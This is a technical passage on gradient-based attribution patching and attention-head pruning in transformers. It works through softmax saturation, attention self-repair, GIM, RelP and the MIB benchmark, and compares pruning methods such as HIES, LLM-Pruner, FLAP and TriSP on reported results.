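For one head at one position, let $s_j$ be the score of position $j$ (the scaled dot product of query and key), so that its attention weight is $A_j = e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j}Z - e^{2s_j}}{Z^2} = A_j(1 - A_j), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_k}e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -A_k A_j \quad (k \neq j).$$

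If $A_j$ is close to 0 or 1, all of these derivatives are close to 0.

With only two keys, the first weight is a sigmoid of the gap between the scores:

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

Suppose the gap is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching then lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.500, a fall of 0.498. The slope at a gap of 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.015, about 1/34 of the actual fall. If moving all of the head's attention from the first token to the second lowers the logit difference by 4, the true effect of the patch is −1.99 and the estimate is −0.06.

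In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that widening the gap to 6 raises the weight by 1.5, but the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Real patching would reveal this overestimate, but the −0.06 would be a false negative.

The same curve applies to longer prompts when only one key's score changes. If $R$ is the sum of the exponentials of the other keys' scores, the weight on the changed key is a sigmoid of $s_j - \log R$. A key with a score of 10 among 99 others with scores of 0 therefore behaves like the higher-scoring of two keys whose scores differ by 5.4.

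### Which scores saturation affects

Patching a head's query or key changes its attention scores, so the effect has to pass through the head's softmax. Patching its values, replacing its output or closing its gate leaves the attention weights unchanged, because these changes take effect after the softmax. A head that puts 99.8% of its attention on "Mary" and copies the name to the output can therefore have an accurate output score even though the gradients at its query and keys are almost zero.

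Saturation in later heads can still distort the output score, because those heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream. For example, in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, some heads matter mainly because they steer the attention of the name movers. If a name mover's attention is saturated, very little gradient flows back through its softmax to the heads that steer it. Their scores then omit most of their effect on the name mover's attention but still include any effects along other paths.

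The problem is more widespread for connections between heads. Two thirds of the 28,512 edges between heads in GPT-2 small lead into a query or a key, so their estimated effects pass through a softmax immediately.

### Recomputing the attention weights

To correct the score of a query, Kramár and colleagues combine the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run and compute the resulting attention weights $A'_{ij}$. Only the rest of the model is then approximated by a straight line:

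$$\hat\Delta_{q_i} = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

In the two-key example, the recomputed weight is 0.5, so the change in attention is exactly −0.498. The estimate becomes −1.99, and any remaining error comes from the later layers.

A key needs a longer sum because every later position can attend to it. Let $A^{(j)}_{im}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $m$ after patching the key at $j$. The corrected score is

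$$\hat\Delta_{k_j} = \sum_i \sum_m \left(A^{(j)}_{im} - A_{im}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{im}}.$$

Recomputing every weight separately for each of $T$ keys takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that only one score changes at each query position, so all the other weights there scale by the same factor. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, on top of the four for ordinary attribution patching.

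They tested the correction on Pythia-12B with the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, comparing each component's estimated rank with its true rank. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these components also changed an attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the weights removed many of these false negatives. The corrected method also did well on a set of 120 IOI prompt pairs.

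The correction applies only to query and key scores. A head's output score still depends on the ordinary gradient through every later softmax, so it can miss the head's effect on a name mover whose attention is saturated.

### Attention self-repair

A softmax gradient can also vanish when no single attention weight is close to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, trace this to redundancy between the positions a head attends to. Let $c_k = \partial M/\partial A_k$ be the rate at which the metric changes with the weight on position $k$. By the chain rule,

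$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = c_j A_j(1 - A_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} c_k A_k A_j.$$

The weights add up to 1, so $1 - A_j = \sum_{k \neq j} A_k$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k (c_j - c_k).$$

The score gradient is a weighted sum of differences. Raising one score takes attention away from the other positions, which has no effect if those positions contribute the same thing.

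In an example from Edin and colleagues, the attention weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values are [1, 1, 0], so the head outputs 1. (A softmax only approaches a weight of exactly 0.) If the output is also the metric, then $c = [1, 1, 0]$, and the gradient at the first score is

$$0.5 \times \left[0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)\right] = 0.$$

Removing the first position from the softmax moves its attention to the second, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The redundancy is between positions within one head, whereas a name mover and its backup are separate heads.

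Here the gradient of zero is correct for each score on its own. It becomes misleading when a single component controls both scores. A query, for example, affects the scores of all positions, and an earlier head can change that query. To see the difference, take scores of [6, 6, 0] with the same values, which give weights of about [0.499, 0.499, 0.001]. Now lower one or both of the high scores to 0:

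| Change | True effect on output | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First score falls from 6 to 0 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| Both high scores fall from 6 to 0 | −0.332 | −0.007 |

If a patched query caused both scores to fall, the gradient would predict only about 2% of the effect. Recomputing the attention weights would give the exact change because it includes every score the query affects.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They considered only the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted cases in which all positions with a weight above 0.01 had similar values of $c$. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. When they removed the two largest scores in these cases together, the effect was consistently larger than the sum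 of the effects of removing each one alone.

The counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose only to obtain a countable set of examples. The counts are also small compared with the number of sets of attention weights a model computes. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 heads, so it computes about 113,000 sets on a text of 336 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets. The experiment therefore confirms that self-repair occurs in real models, but it does not show that self-repair distorts most head scores.

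### GIM's three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate joint effects. GIM runs the model normally but changes three rules of the backward pass. The result replaces the metric's gradient in the attribution patching formula and requires about the same amount of compute.

GIM uses a higher softmax temperature in the backward pass, dividing the scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax. This flattens the attention weights, so positions with very low weights count for more. In the [6, 6, 0] example, the weights become [0.488, 0.488, 0.024]. With these weights, the gradient formula gives an estimate of −0.07 for lowering one of the high scores and −0.14 for lowering both. The estimate for both is now 43% of the true effect instead of 2%, but the estimate for one is about 58 times too large.

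When removing a component shortens the residual stream, normalisation scales up everything that remains, which hides part of the component's effect. GIM treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested for attribution patching. The earlier examples showed that this can improve the estimate for large changes in direction but can make it worse for a small change from a single head.

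**Halved gradients at products.** When the same input affects both factors of a product, the gradient can count its effect twice. Edin and colleagues give an example with an input $X = 3$, a query $Q = 4X = 12$ and a key $K = 5X = 15$. Their product is 180, so setting $X$ to 0 lowers it by 180. But the derivative of the product is

$$4K + 5Q = 60 + 60 = 120,$$

and multiplying by the displacement of 3 gives 360. GIM halves the gradient, which gives the right answer. It does this where queries meet keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where the two branches of a gated MLP meet.

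Halving is exact in this example because the replacement is zero. The product equals $20X^2$, and its tangent at $X = 3$ is twice as steep as the line from that point to the origin. If the corrupted value of $X$ were 2 instead, the product would fall by 100. The ordinary estimate would be 120, an error of 20, and the halved estimate would be 60, an error of 40. Edin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the rule assumes the patched component affects both factors equally. If an earlier head changes only the query, the product is linear in that change, so the ordinary estimate is correct and the halved one is half the true value.

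They tested each change by removing it from GIM and using the resulting method to score input tokens, which takes less computation than scoring edges. One measure was the average fall in the model's output as they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. With Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes/no questions, the average fall was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the higher temperature, 0.37 without the constant divisor and 0.09 without the halving. The temperature also made little difference in most of the other comparisons. Most of GIM's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from the constant divisor and the halving, rather than the higher temperature, which was designed for attention self-repair.

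### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

GIM's strongest results come from Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for finding circuits. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark skips most pairs of model and task in which the model performs poorly, leaving 11 pairs, counting ARC's easy and hard questions as separate tasks.

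Each method scores the edges between components. The benchmark then keeps the top edges, at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of all edges, and patches everything outside the circuit with values from another prompt. Let $m(C)$ be the logit difference with circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the logit difference with everything patched. The circuit's faithfulness is

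$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −1 with everything patched, a circuit that reaches 1 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and one that reaches 5 has a faithfulness of 1.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out edges that work against the right answer.

The benchmark combines the ten sizes into two scores:

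$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer as strongly as possible. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the gap from the full model mentioned earlier. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including undesirable behaviour.

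Large circuits dominate both scores because the range from 10% to 100% of the edges makes up nine tenths of the area. A random choice of edges gets a CPR of about 0.25 even if none of its partial circuits work. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, and the benchmark draws a straight line between the points at 50% and 100%, so the triangle under that line has an area of 0.25.

Edin and colleagues combined GIM with edge attribution patching and compared it with existing methods. The averages over the 11 combinations were:

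| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Integrated-gradient version | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The integrated-gradient version averages gradients at several points between the two prompts' embeddings. GIM had the highest CPR of the methods compared on 10 of the 11 combinations. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.26, no better than random edges, while GIM scored 2.02. Edin and colleagues had tuned the temperature on other tasks, not on this benchmark.

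The tie on CMD limits what we can conclude about GIM's accuracy from its CPR results. The benchmark selects edges by signed score for CPR but by absolute score for CMD, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may mainly be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They also object to CMD because a method can score worse for correctly including harmful edges. But a high CPR does not mean that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. GIM scores 3.54 on IOI in Gemma-2 because its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

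Exact patching of single edges does not always score highest on this benchmark either. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only three of the combinations. Its CPR was slightly higher than GIM's on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 2.24), but lower on IOI in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 against 2.02) and on multiple-choice questions in the same model (0.85 against 2.47). They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may have lowered its scores. They also note that it measures each edge separately, whereas the benchmark patches many edges at once.

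### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass for a different purpose: they want to predict the effect of patching one component more accurately. Their method, relevance patching, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs by passing it backward under special rules. It multiplies each displacement by a coefficient $\rho$ from these rules instead of the gradient:

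$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \rho.$$

The number of passes is the same as for attribution patching.

Like GIM, RelP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant and halves gradients in gated MLPs. It also changes the backward pass through activation functions such as GELU, which equals $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ constant, which replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. At $x = -1$, GELU is −0.159 and its true slope is −0.083. If $x$ rises to 0, the output rises by 0.159. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.083, but RelP's slope of 0.159 gives the exact change. As with halving, the rule is exact when the replacement is zero, but it can be less accurate than the gradient for a small change.

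Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the measured effects for four of them:

| Model | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
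| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP helped most with MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, it was slightly worse in GPT-2 small and much better in GPT-2 large. In five of the other six models, it raised the correlation by less than 0.04. RelP's correlation for attention outputs in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, was only 0.569. Correlation does not depend on scale, so these results do not show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

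RelP does not correct saturated attention. The framework includes a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in these experiments, so the backward pass through each softmax was unchanged. Edin and colleagues object that such a rule can discard crucial information. It would block every path through queries and keys, so a head that mattered only by affecting where later heads attend would score zero.

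RelP also does well at finding circuits. On a subject–verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which tested Llama 3.1 on the MIB benchmark, RelP had the best CMD score on three of the five tasks and the second-best on the other two.

### Joint effects and single heads

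Zhang and Wang tested GIM on a different problem, estimating the effect of patching one head at a time. When they compared the estimates with real patching, GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its average error for the top five heads was 55% of the range of true effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. On the same task and model in the MIB benchmark, however, GIM's CPR was nearly twice that of edge attribution patching.

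The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%. Even there, it was worse at identifying which heads had the largest effects.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. MIB tests whether a method ranks edges usefully when many are patched together, while Zhang and Wang compare the size of each head's estimated effect with a separate measurement. GIM's rules can improve the ranking while making individual estimates less accurate. For example, if an earlier head's output affects a later head only through the later head's values, the attention weights stay fixed and the later head's output changes linearly. The ordinary gradient is exact for this step, but GIM halves it. If the effect passes through the values of two later heads, GIM reduces the estimate to a quarter. Such errors may explain part of GIM's poor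 result on single heads, although Zhang and Wang did not test its three changes separately.

Zhang and Wang accept that estimating edges accurately is a different goal from estimating individual components accurately, and that their result does not rule out using GIM to find circuits. Edin and colleagues likewise write that the choice between a joint and an individual estimate depends on the causal question. A joint estimate is appropriate if the intervention would change several interacting attention scores, and an individual one if it would not. GIM is calculated as if every intervention changed all of the interacting scores, with no check on whether it does.

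The evidence favours the ordinary gradient over GIM for predicting the effect of patching a single head. The case for GIM is stronger for finding a set of edges that together favour the right answer. GIM's results on the MIB benchmark do not establish that it would choose better heads to prune, because MIB tests edges and patches them with values from another prompt instead of deleting heads.

Zhang and Wang also argue that GIM and the correction for queries and keys both address the wrong source of error. They attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the curvature of the function immediately after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they derived the local curvature for the activation functions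 of MLP neurons, and they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it scores different components. Their result is therefore weak evidence against recomputing a saturated softmax, since the two-key example shows that the step immediately after the patch can cause nearly all of the error.

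## Removing many heads at once

Pruning removes heads in sets, but each score described so far estimates the importance of a single head. Adding the scores gives the importance of the set only if the heads do not interact, and heads that can compensate for each other's removal interact strongly.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Take two heads with gates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and suppose that the model's output is

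$$f(m_1, m_2) = 1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2).$$

This is the OR gate again, now written with gates. The output is 1 as long as either gate is fully open. The gate gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_1} = 1 - m_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_2} = 1 - m_1,$$

and both are 0 at full strength. Removing either head changes nothing, so each gradient is correct for its own head. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. (Averaging the gradients while both gates close together would give each head half of this cost, which is how integrated gradients can share credit between redundant heads.)

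To see what the sum of the scores leaves out, let $g_h$ be the gate gradient of head $h$ and $H_{hk}$ the second derivative with respect to the gates of heads $h$ and $k$, all measured in the full model. Removing a set $S$ lowers each of its gates by 1. To second order, the metric changes by

$$\Delta(S) \approx -\sum_{h \in S} g_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h \in S} H_{hh} + \sum_{\substack{h < k \\ h,k \in S}} H_{hk}.$$

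The first sum is the first-order estimate, and the second corrects for curvature in each head's own gate. An exact ablation of each head on its own captures both. The third sum contains the cross terms, which no experiment on single heads can detect. In the example, $g_1$, $g_2$, $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ are all 0 and $H_{12} = -1$, so the cross term accounts for the whole change.

A set of $n$ heads has $n(n-1)/2$ cross terms, a number that grows much faster than $n$. Suppose that removing each head raises the loss by 0.01 on its own and each pair adds another 0.001. Removing 10 heads then raises the loss by 0.145, not far above the 0.1 obtained by summing the individual effects. Removing 72 heads, half of those in GPT-2 small, raises it by 3.28 instead of 0.72. This growth could explain why a model often works well through the early stages of pruning and then fails suddenly.

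Removing two heads together can also reduce the output by less than the sum of their individual effects. If one head depends on information from another, the output may behave like $f = m_1 m_2$. Both gate gradients are 1, and removing either head lowers the output by 1, so an additive score predicts a drop of 2 for the pair. Removing both lowers it by only 1, because the second head contributes nothing once the first is gone. The cross term here is +1. An additive score therefore overestimates the damage from removing such a pair and may lead an engineer to prune heads that are more useful.

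Heads can interact through the loss even if their contributions to the logits add up. Suppose that two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes to it. With the logistic loss, removing one head raises the loss by 0.11, and removing both raises it by 0.67, three times the sum of the two individual effects. The gate gradients predict a rise of only 0.07 for the pair. The effects would add up exactly if the metric were the logit difference.

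### Pruning in order of score

In 2019, Michel and colleagues found that they could remove all but the best head from any one of BERT's 12 layers, leaving the other layers intact, without significantly changing accuracy on MultiNLI. This benchmark tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. But they could not reduce every layer to one head without retraining the model or losing much of its accuracy.

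They then ranked all the heads in each model by normalised gate-gradient score and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest. Quality dropped sharply once more than about 20% of the translation model's 288 heads, or about 40% of BERT's 144, had been removed. Both limits are about 58 heads.

The translation model depended more on its encoder-decoder attention, through which the output text draws on the source sentence, than on its self-attention. It failed catastrophically when more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads were removed. With only 20% of the heads left in the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, it still produced reasonable translations, with a BLEU score of around 30. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches but hardly changed its speed on small ones.

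Removing heads in order of their measured individual effects gave worse results than removing them in gradient order, even though the measured order had an advantage for the translation model. It had this advantage because Michel and colleagues measured the effects on the same test set they used to evaluate the pruned model, while the gradient scores came from earlier years' test sets.

Noise is one likely reason, since few single removals in the encoder changed BLEU significantly and the order of the other heads may be largely a matter of chance. BLEU changes only when the output text does, and accuracy only when the model picks a different label, while the gradient of the loss also reflects smaller shifts in the predicted probabilities. Normalisation may have helped too, because it spreads the removals more evenly over the layers. Michel and colleagues do not mention normalising the measured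 effects.

The gradient can also have a real advantage when one head is a backup for another. Suppose that the output is

$$f = m_1 + m_2(1 - m_1)^2,$$

so that the second head takes over only as the first one fades. Removing either head alone changes nothing, and an order based on measured effects has no reason to keep either. The gate gradients, however, are 1 for the main head and 0 for the backup. Pruning by gradient removes the backup first, at no cost, and keeps the main head. Nanda's observation that attribution patching can make redundant heads look important fits this pattern. But the advantage depends on the form of the redundancy, since both gradients are 0 in the OR gate. Michel and colleagues did not test which of these explanations accounts for their result.

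### Recomputing the scores

In one-shot pruning, the engineer scores the heads once and removes as many as needed. Iterative pruning removes a few, scores the remaining heads in the smaller model and repeats. In the OR gate, removing the first head raises the gate gradient of the second from 0 to 1, which is exactly what its removal would now cost. More generally, after the removal of a set $S$, the gate gradient of a remaining head $k$ is approximately

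$$g_k - \sum_{j \in S} H_{kj}.$$

Recomputing the gradients therefore includes the cross terms with all heads already removed, without calculating any second derivatives. It misses interactions with heads that will be removed later and interactions between heads removed in the same step. If one step removes both heads of the OR gate, the scores are recomputed only after both are gone. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more computation. Pruning a 144-head model in steps of 10% takes about ten rounds of scoring, while removing one head at a time takes up to 144.

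*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recomputes all scores after removing each head, which takes a lot of computation. Its score is not a Taylor estimate. For each head, it calculates the average size of the gradients at the query, key and value matrices, then multiplies the three averages. These are gradients of the size of the model's output rather than of the loss. Each model below performs a different classification task, and the numbers of removed heads are calculated from the parameter counts reported in the paper.

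| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentiment of financial news | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| ALBERT | MultiNLI | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa | Sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Identifying languages | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

(ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in all of its 12 layers, so removing three of them affects every layer.)

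Guo and Sheridan removed 64% to 81% of the heads in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, far more than the 40% that Michel and colleagues could remove from BERT. But BERT and XLM-RoBERTa lost 7 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, and ALBERT lost almost 7 points with only a quarter of its heads removed. Guo and Sheridan show that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers, which supports recomputing the scores, but they do not show how much recomputing helps. They mainly compare their method with a one-time ranking by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, so the methods differ in both the score and the schedule. A comparison with a one-time ranking by Guo and Sheridan's own score would have isolated the effect of recomputing.

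The product of three gradients can also underestimate a head's importance. If the head's attention is saturated, the gradients at its query and key matrices are close to zero, and so is the product, even if the model depends on the head's output. Recomputing the product after removing other heads helps only if those removals end the saturation.

### An additive score with an additive bound

Choi and colleagues keep the one-shot ranking but change the score. Their Head Importance-Entropy Score (HIES) is

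$$\mathrm{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\hat I_h + (1 - \alpha)(1 - \hat E_h),$$

where $\hat I_h$ is the gate-gradient score and $\hat E_h$ the attention entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term protects heads that concentrate on a few tokens. In BERT, the averages over eight language-understanding tasks were:

| Heads removed | Random | Gate score | HIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
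| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

The 15.2% improvement mentioned earlier comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 59.5 to 68.5 at 50% pruning. The average gain at 50% pruning was about 2 points. Setting $\alpha$ close to 1 reproduces the gate ranking, so a tuned combination can hardly do worse than the gate score on the data used for tuning. On LLaMA-2-7B, HIES improved average accuracy over the gate score by up to 10.5% with 10% to 60% of the heads removed.

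As the HIES paper describes it, the entropy-only baseline removes the heads with the most concentrated attention first, which are the heads that HIES tries to keep. The baseline's poor results therefore do not show how well entropy alone would work if the heads with the least concentrated attention were removed first.

The theoretical support for the method is the bound mentioned earlier on the rise in loss from removing a set $S$:

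$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \le \sum_{h \in S} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h \in S} \|z_h\|^2.$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's output before the output projection, and $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. A sum over single heads can bound a loss with cross terms because $\beta$ covers the worst case, in which every removal pushes the layer's output in the most sharply curved direction.

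The earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference shows how loose this bound is. If each head's output is the number 2 and the projection just adds the two outputs, the gate scores contribute 0.07 to the bound and the curvature term contributes 2. Removing both heads raises the loss by 0.67. The bound holds, but nearly all of it comes from the curvature term, which a ranking by gate score ignores.

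Choi and colleagues argue that the curvature term is usually small, but they assume that no head has a gate score far below what the size of its output would suggest. Redundant heads violate this assumption because they can write large outputs and still have gate scores of zero. Choi and colleagues also calculate $\beta$ as if no later layers followed, so their numerical bound does not cover a backup head in a later layer that changes its output when an earlier head is removed.

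They also prove that removing the heads with the lowest HIES is optimal, but only in the sense that it minimizes the sum of the removed heads' HIES values. Sorting by any additive score minimizes that score's sum in the same way. The sum of HIES values does not bound the loss, because the rescaling gives a head with the lowest gate score and the highest entropy an HIES of exactly 0, no matter how much damage its removal does.

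### Counting the interactions within a layer

Interactions are easier to calculate if the goal is to preserve each layer's output instead of the final loss. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, prune each layer in this way. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so removing a set $S$ changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of the removed terms. The expected squared error is

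$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{h \in S} a_h\Big\|^2 = \sum_{h \in S}\sum_{k \in S} Q_{hk}, \qquad Q_{hk} = \mathbb{E}\langle a_h, a_k \rangle,$$

where the inner product runs over all positions. The formula has no terms beyond pairs. Two heads that write the same vector have a positive $Q_{hk}$, and removing both causes four times the error of removing one. If they write opposite vectors, removing both causes no error at all.

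Testing every possible set would take too long, so Xu and colleagues search greedily. They start with an empty set and repeatedly add the head with the smallest marginal cost,

$$Q_{hh} + 2\sum_{j \in S} Q_{hj}.$$

Suppose four heads write the numbers 3, −3, 2 and 2, two must be removed, and the error is the square of the removed numbers' sum. Scored separately, the heads have errors of 9, 9, 4 and 4, so a simple ranking removes both 2s, for a joint error of 16. The greedy search also removes a 2 first, but then removes the −3, which leaves an error of 1. Removing 3 and −3 would give an error of 0, but the search misses this pair because removing either one first gives a larger error than removing a 2.

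Xu and colleagues applied the method to both heads and MLP neurons. Ignoring the interactions in LLaMA-2-7B lowered average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks from 54.9% to 52.1% at 30% pruning and from 44.9% to 40.9% at 50%. Interactions therefore matter more when more units are removed, as expected from the larger number of cross terms. At 30%, however, ignoring them gave slightly better predictions on one of two text collections.

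They also report that interactions between units make up more than 60% of the total size of the entries of $Q$ in most layers. This figure is easy to misread, partly because a layer with 32 heads has 992 off-diagonal entries and only 32 diagonal ones. The share would reach 60% even if the average interaction were a twentieth of the average individual error. The calculation also uses absolute values, so positive and negative interactions that would cancel in the actual error both increase the share.

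The squared error penalizes changes in the layer's output equally in every direction, even directions that don't affect the loss. Products of gate gradients can instead weight interactions within a layer by their effect on the loss. The squared error also leaves out interactions between layers. Xu and colleagues set each layer's pruning rate by the size of the gradient at its output, pruning less where the gradient is large. Varying the rate this way mattered more than accounting for interactions. With the same rate in every layer, accuracy at 50% pruning fell to 34.0%.

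### Coupled groups in large language models

LLM-Pruner (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) applied first-order scores to the pruning of large language models. *TriSP* (Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh, 2026) describes the method, which groups weights that depend on each other and must be removed together. A head's group consists of its parts of the query, key, value and output matrices. LLM-Pruner scores each group with a first-order Taylor expansion and approximate second-order information, then removes the lowest-scoring groups. It restores some of the lost quality with LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices without changing the original weights.

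"Coupled" here refers to the model's structure. Grouping ensures the remaining matrices still fit together, but it does not detect that two heads do the same job. A name mover head and its backup belong to separate groups, and each can receive a low score because of the other.

Groups also differ greatly in size. In LLaMA-2-7B, a head has about 2.1 million weights and an MLP neuron about 12,000, so removing one head saves as many weights as removing 171 neurons. In models whose heads share keys and values, the shared matrices can be removed only when all the heads that use them are removed.

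Kara laouar and colleagues point out that LLM-Pruner has to store a gradient for every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. FLAP, a later method, doesn't use gradients. It scores a unit by how much its activations vary, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. It can also add a constant to the layer's output to replace the average output of the units it removed. TriSP takes the geometric mean of two scores, one based on weights and activations and the other on weights, activations and gradients. The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning tasks for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 63.8% unpruned. "Recovery" means LoRA for LLM-Pruner and TriSP, and the added constant for FLAP.

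| Method | 20% pruned | With recovery | 50% pruned | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 56.4 | 58.8 | 34.1 | 41.0 |
| FLAP | 54.5 | 56.3 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| TriSP | 59.4 | 61.0 | 43.1 | 48.2 |

Without recovery, LLM-Pruner did slightly better than FLAP at 20% pruning and much worse at 50%. A gradient measured in the full model may become less relevant as more of the model is removed, which would explain this result, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

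A more controlled comparison on Vicuna-7B tested the two halves of the TriSP score, one with gradients and one without, by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). At 20% pruning, the two were almost equal, at 8.91 with gradients and 8.92 without. At 40%, the half without gradients was better, at 16.12 against 17.14, and the combination reached 15.83. The distribution of pruning across layers had a much larger effect. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50%, pruning every layer equally gave a perplexity of 53.5, compared with 27.6 when the method chose a separate rate for each layer.

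### Scores without gradients

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, go further and score heads from the weights alone, without running the model. They calculate the size of each row of a head's query, key and value matrices, and of each column of its output matrix. A head's score is the total amount by which these sizes exceed a threshold, set two standard deviations above the layer's average. They compared it with a gradient score that adds up the absolute products of weights and gradients. The perplexities after pruning only heads were:

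| Model | Gradient, 12.5% | Weights only, 12.5% | Gradient, 25% | Weights only, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.8 | 7.3 | 81.8 | 10.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 28.5 | 18.5 | not reported | 27.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 11.1 | 20.4 | 17.7 | 41.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 22.5 | 13.3 | 121.0 |

Neither score is consistently better. The gaps became very large at 50% pruning. On RoBERTa-large, the weight score gave 46 and the gradient score gave 13,485, while on LLaMA-3-8B the gradient score gave 48 and the weight score gave 7,227. The gradient score sums the absolute values for individual weights, so these results do not directly test the gate gradient.

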